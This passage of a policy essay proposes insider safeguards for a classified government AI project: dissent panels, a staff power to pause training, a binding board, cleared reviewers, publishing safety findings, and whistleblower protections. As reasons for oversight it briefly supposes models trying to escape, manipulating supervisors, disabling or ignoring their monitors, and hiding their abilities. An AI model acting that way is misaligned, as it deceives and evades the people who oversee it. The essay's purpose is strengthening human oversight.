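She therefore suggests that a surrogate present the case while the employee stays anonymous. The surrogate could take the panel's questions back to the employee, so the panel could test the argument without learning the employee's name. But in a small compartment, the argument may reveal who made it. If only five people saw a test, a manager guessing at random would be right one time in five, and he might be able to use the network's logs to identify the employee.

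Anonymity could also protect someone who invented complaints to disrupt the project. The surrogate could record the employee's name and release it only if an independent investigator found that the complaint was fraudulent. Employees would then have to trust that nobody would use the exception to identify an honest critic.

### The power to pause training

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any technical employee could halt a training run. A model might become dangerous before its training ends, for example by trying to escape from the project's computers or by manipulating the people who supervise it, and a junior engineer might be the first to notice. She would contact the senior colleague on duty, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, so that the model could not talk them out of acting.

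A longer pause would need agreement from more senior people. Within the hour, the engineer might have to justify her decision to the teams that monitor compliance and risk. If they found the threat credible, the project's board and a senior government official would hear of it within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

Factories already give workers a similar power. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line if they suspect a fault. Airlines train junior crew to speak up because accidents have happened when crew members stayed silent. American law gives workers a narrower right. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably feared could kill or seriously injure him. That right did not let him stop others from doing the task.

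An engineer with the power to pause the project would have some of the leverage James Comey had in 2004, because it could not continue until someone dealt with her objection. The Chicago scientists of 1945 had no such power, and officials could leave their petition in a file.

The training time lost to false alarms would depend on how quickly the project could resolve them. Suppose 500 people can stop training, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm in any week. The project would average 26 false alarms a year. If each took an hour to resolve, the project would lose about 0.3 percent of its training time. If each took three days and none overlapped, it would lose 78 days, or more than a fifth of the year.

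A spy could raise false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage, though a saboteur could try again the next day. The project could take the power to pause work away from anyone who abused it, but managers might then use that rule against a sincere objector. In a weaker version of her proposal, staff could only request a pause, and reviewers would quickly decide. She prefers to let staff pause work at once because nobody can yet rule out that an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours.

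An engineer with the power to halt a training run might also not use it. If she has already raised two false alarms, she may hesitate to raise a third, especially if her colleagues lost a night's work each time. And halting a run does nothing about a finished model that the military is already using.

### A board that can overrule the project's leaders

The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal authority over the project. The project's leaders would need its approval before training a model with a new level of computing power, using a model internally for research, or giving a model access to more systems. Technical staff would have to present a safety case to get approval. The board could make easily reversible decisions by a simple majority, but riskier ones would need a supermajority.

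A supermajority rule would help an employee who had lost an argument with her managers. If a board of five needed four votes to proceed, she could block the plan by persuading two members. The board would also have to see the dissent panel's reports as well as the managers' safety case, so that her objection reached its members.

The Interim Committee of 1945 could only advise the president, and the four scientists who advised it were not members. A stronger precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The Senate confirms its five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners can make binding rules, which is closer to what Hastings-Woodhouse wants.

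Whatever its legal powers, a board might be reluctant to block a project the president wanted if he could dismiss its members as easily as Trump dismissed inspectors general. Suitable members would also be hard to find, because many experts on frontier models might already work for the project, and many other AI researchers know little about the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR.

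The board might also have to judge safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers can't yet make a complete safety case for such models, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. If China were six months behind, a three-month pause would use up half the American lead. Officials would then press the board to accept weaker evidence. Aschenbrenner also thought the United States might need to spend some of its lead on safety, so the two sides disagree more about who should decide on a pause than about whether to have one.

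### Cleared lawyers and outside reviewers

An employee considering any of these procedures needs advice from someone who does not work for her managers. At present, she is not allowed to describe a classified test to a lawyer who lacks the right access, so she may have to work out for herself which law protects her. Forethought also wants independent auditors to have enough access to check whether a project's claims are accurate and its redactions appropriate.

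A project could solve both problems by clearing a small group of independent lawyers and technical reviewers before work began. It would admit them to its compartments and let any employee consult them without telling her manager. Congress set a precedent in 2015 when it allowed independent lawyers to argue before the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance. The project would have to clear the group in advance because a Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, and a dispute over a training run might last only a week.

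The government would still control these outsiders' access. It could revoke a troublesome reviewer's clearance, and she would find it hard to challenge the decision in court. The contract could discourage this by requiring the project to stop certain work until it had admitted a replacement.

Every outside reviewer is another person who might leak. Adding 15 reviewers to a project of 300 people would increase the number of people with access by only 5 percent, but a reviewer with access to every compartment could reveal far more than a typical engineer. The project could reduce the risk by making reviewers work in its secure rooms and leave their notes there.

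### Keeping safety findings unclassified

These internal procedures would not help the public judge whether the project was safe. A rule could prevent officials from classifying certain basic findings, such as that a model had disabled its monitor, how often it did so and whether the project fixed the problem. The model's weights, its training methods and the exact test questions could stay secret.

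Executive Order 13526 already forbids officials from classifying information to hide errors, or classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Neither provision would help much here, because officials could easily argue that a flaw in a military model concerns national security. A closer precedent is the Defense Department's twice-yearly report to Congress on its inspector general's findings. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the department must publish the report within 60 days, without the parts that might threaten national security.

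Publishing even a bare finding can be dangerous. If an enemy learned that an Army model sometimes ignored its monitor, it might look for a way to make that happen in battle. The rule could give the project a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix a fault before publishing the finding. Officials might still claim that every finding revealed a secret method, so an independent body would have to settle such disputes.

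If the rule worked, it would make objecting easier. A researcher could discuss the published finding with uncleared colleagues and could cite it as her reason for resigning. Her former managers could not then deny that the problem existed.

### Wider protection for reasonable beliefs

The law for federal contractors covers a danger only if it is "substantial and specific". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, an idea she takes from an earlier proposal. The wider wording would probably cover a researcher who found that a model was hiding its abilities but could not yet say what harm would follow.

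She also endorses a proposal to name dissent channels in the Whistleblower Protection Act and would add them to the contractors' law. Neither change would be enough if an intelligence agency ran the project, because the contractors' law excludes intelligence work. Congress would also have to amend the separate protections for intelligence staff and contractors.

The wider wording would be risky if it covered disclosures to anyone. An employee might reasonably believe that publishing all the project's secrets would slow the race and make a catastrophe less likely. If the law protected only reports to people with the right clearance, a mistaken report would waste investigators' time but would not leak anything. Managers might complain that they could not discipline someone who kept repeating a rejected warning, but the law could require new evidence for a second report on the same problem.

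### A whistleblower office

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 people who reported wrongdoing in cases from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker chose the cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. Intelligence was the most common field, with a fifth of the cases, and three cases involved the NSA.

At least 57 percent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and at least 43 percent suffered harm to their careers. In at least 40 percent of cases, they were discouraged partly by doubt that anyone would act on a report. Half first reported the problem to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider. If AI researchers behave the same way, some staff on a classified project are likely to look for help elsewhere when managers ignore a complaint. An office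 with cleared investigators would give them someone they could lawfully tell.

Beri and Baker want a single whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. They model it mainly on the whistleblower programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The AI office would pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website, and advise people unsure whether they had seen a violation.

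The office was designed to help enforce AI regulations, so it would have to change to handle classified work. If the government ran the project itself, there might be no fine to share. An employee could not lawfully send a classified test report through a public website, and a secure government network would probably record who sent it. The office would therefore need its own secure rooms, where employees could describe a problem in person.

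Understaffing could also make such an office ineffective. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and according to a critic cited by Beri and Baker, only 30 to 50 staff sort them, or about 500 to 830 tips each. An office for one classified project would receive far fewer reports, but judging even one might require experts to repeat a difficult test.

Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as investigators rarely act on them. For a secret project, the more serious security risk is that foreign spies would badly want the office's evidence of the worst flaws in the country's most powerful AI systems.

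Their sample cannot show how often whistleblowing succeeds. It includes only people who managed to report something, and it favours famous cases, so it probably leaves out many anonymous ones. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Investigators identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, both of whom had leaked classified material.

### What a company could write into a contract now

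| Safeguard | What a company could do now | What would need legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent panel and surrogates | Create them, and ask the agency to admit the panel to the relevant compartments | Clear legal protection for the people who use them |
| Power to pause training | Give it to staff for the company's own training runs | A lasting right to pause a government project |
| Board with binding authority | Give an independent board a veto over the company's decisions | Authority over government officials |
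| Cleared lawyers and reviewers | Write a list of them into the contract, with a right for staff to consult them privately | A right of access that the agency cannot withdraw |
| Unclassified safety findings | Agree with the agency on a list of findings that it will not classify | A rule for agencies that have not agreed |
| Protection for reasonable beliefs | Promise not to punish employees for reports to authorised recipients | Protection against other employers and against loss of a clearance |
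| Whistleblower office | Pay for independent legal advice | An office with power to investigate and to protect people who report |

A president could introduce some of the changes in the right-hand column by executive order, but the next president could reverse them.

A company has the most freedom to keep insider checks before it delivers a model. Under Trump's June memorandum, the Pentagon would probably reject a contract that let engineers switch off a model already in use. But nobody depends on a model still in training, so a company could let its staff pause its training runs without conflicting with the memorandum, unless the contract's delivery date left no time for pauses.

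Forethought favours contract terms partly because the government cannot change them on its own. An agency may also accept some independent scrutiny, as the Pentagon did when OpenAI arranged to keep cleared researchers "in the loop". But an agency can choose another supplier and punish the one that refused, as happened with Anthropic. An employee usually has no right to enforce a contract between her employer and the government. The company could help by putting the same promises in her employment contract.

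Congress could do more through the bills it passes every year for the military and the intelligence agencies. Forethought points out that members can add provisions to these bills more easily than they can pass a separate law. It also suggests drafting a plan for a government AI project in advance, because officials responding to a crisis tend to use whatever plan already exists. The plan could include compulsory outside audits and an expiry date for the project's powers.

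Lab employees could demand these protections before their employers sign another classified contract. Forethought proposes a coalition, inspired by the Federation of American Scientists, of researchers from different companies who would refuse to work on certain uses of AI. Members would pledge individually, which Forethought thinks would avoid problems under competition law. Companies currently pay these researchers very high salaries, so a threat to stop work would be expensive to ignore. The threat would be much less effective once AI systems could do the researchers' jobs.
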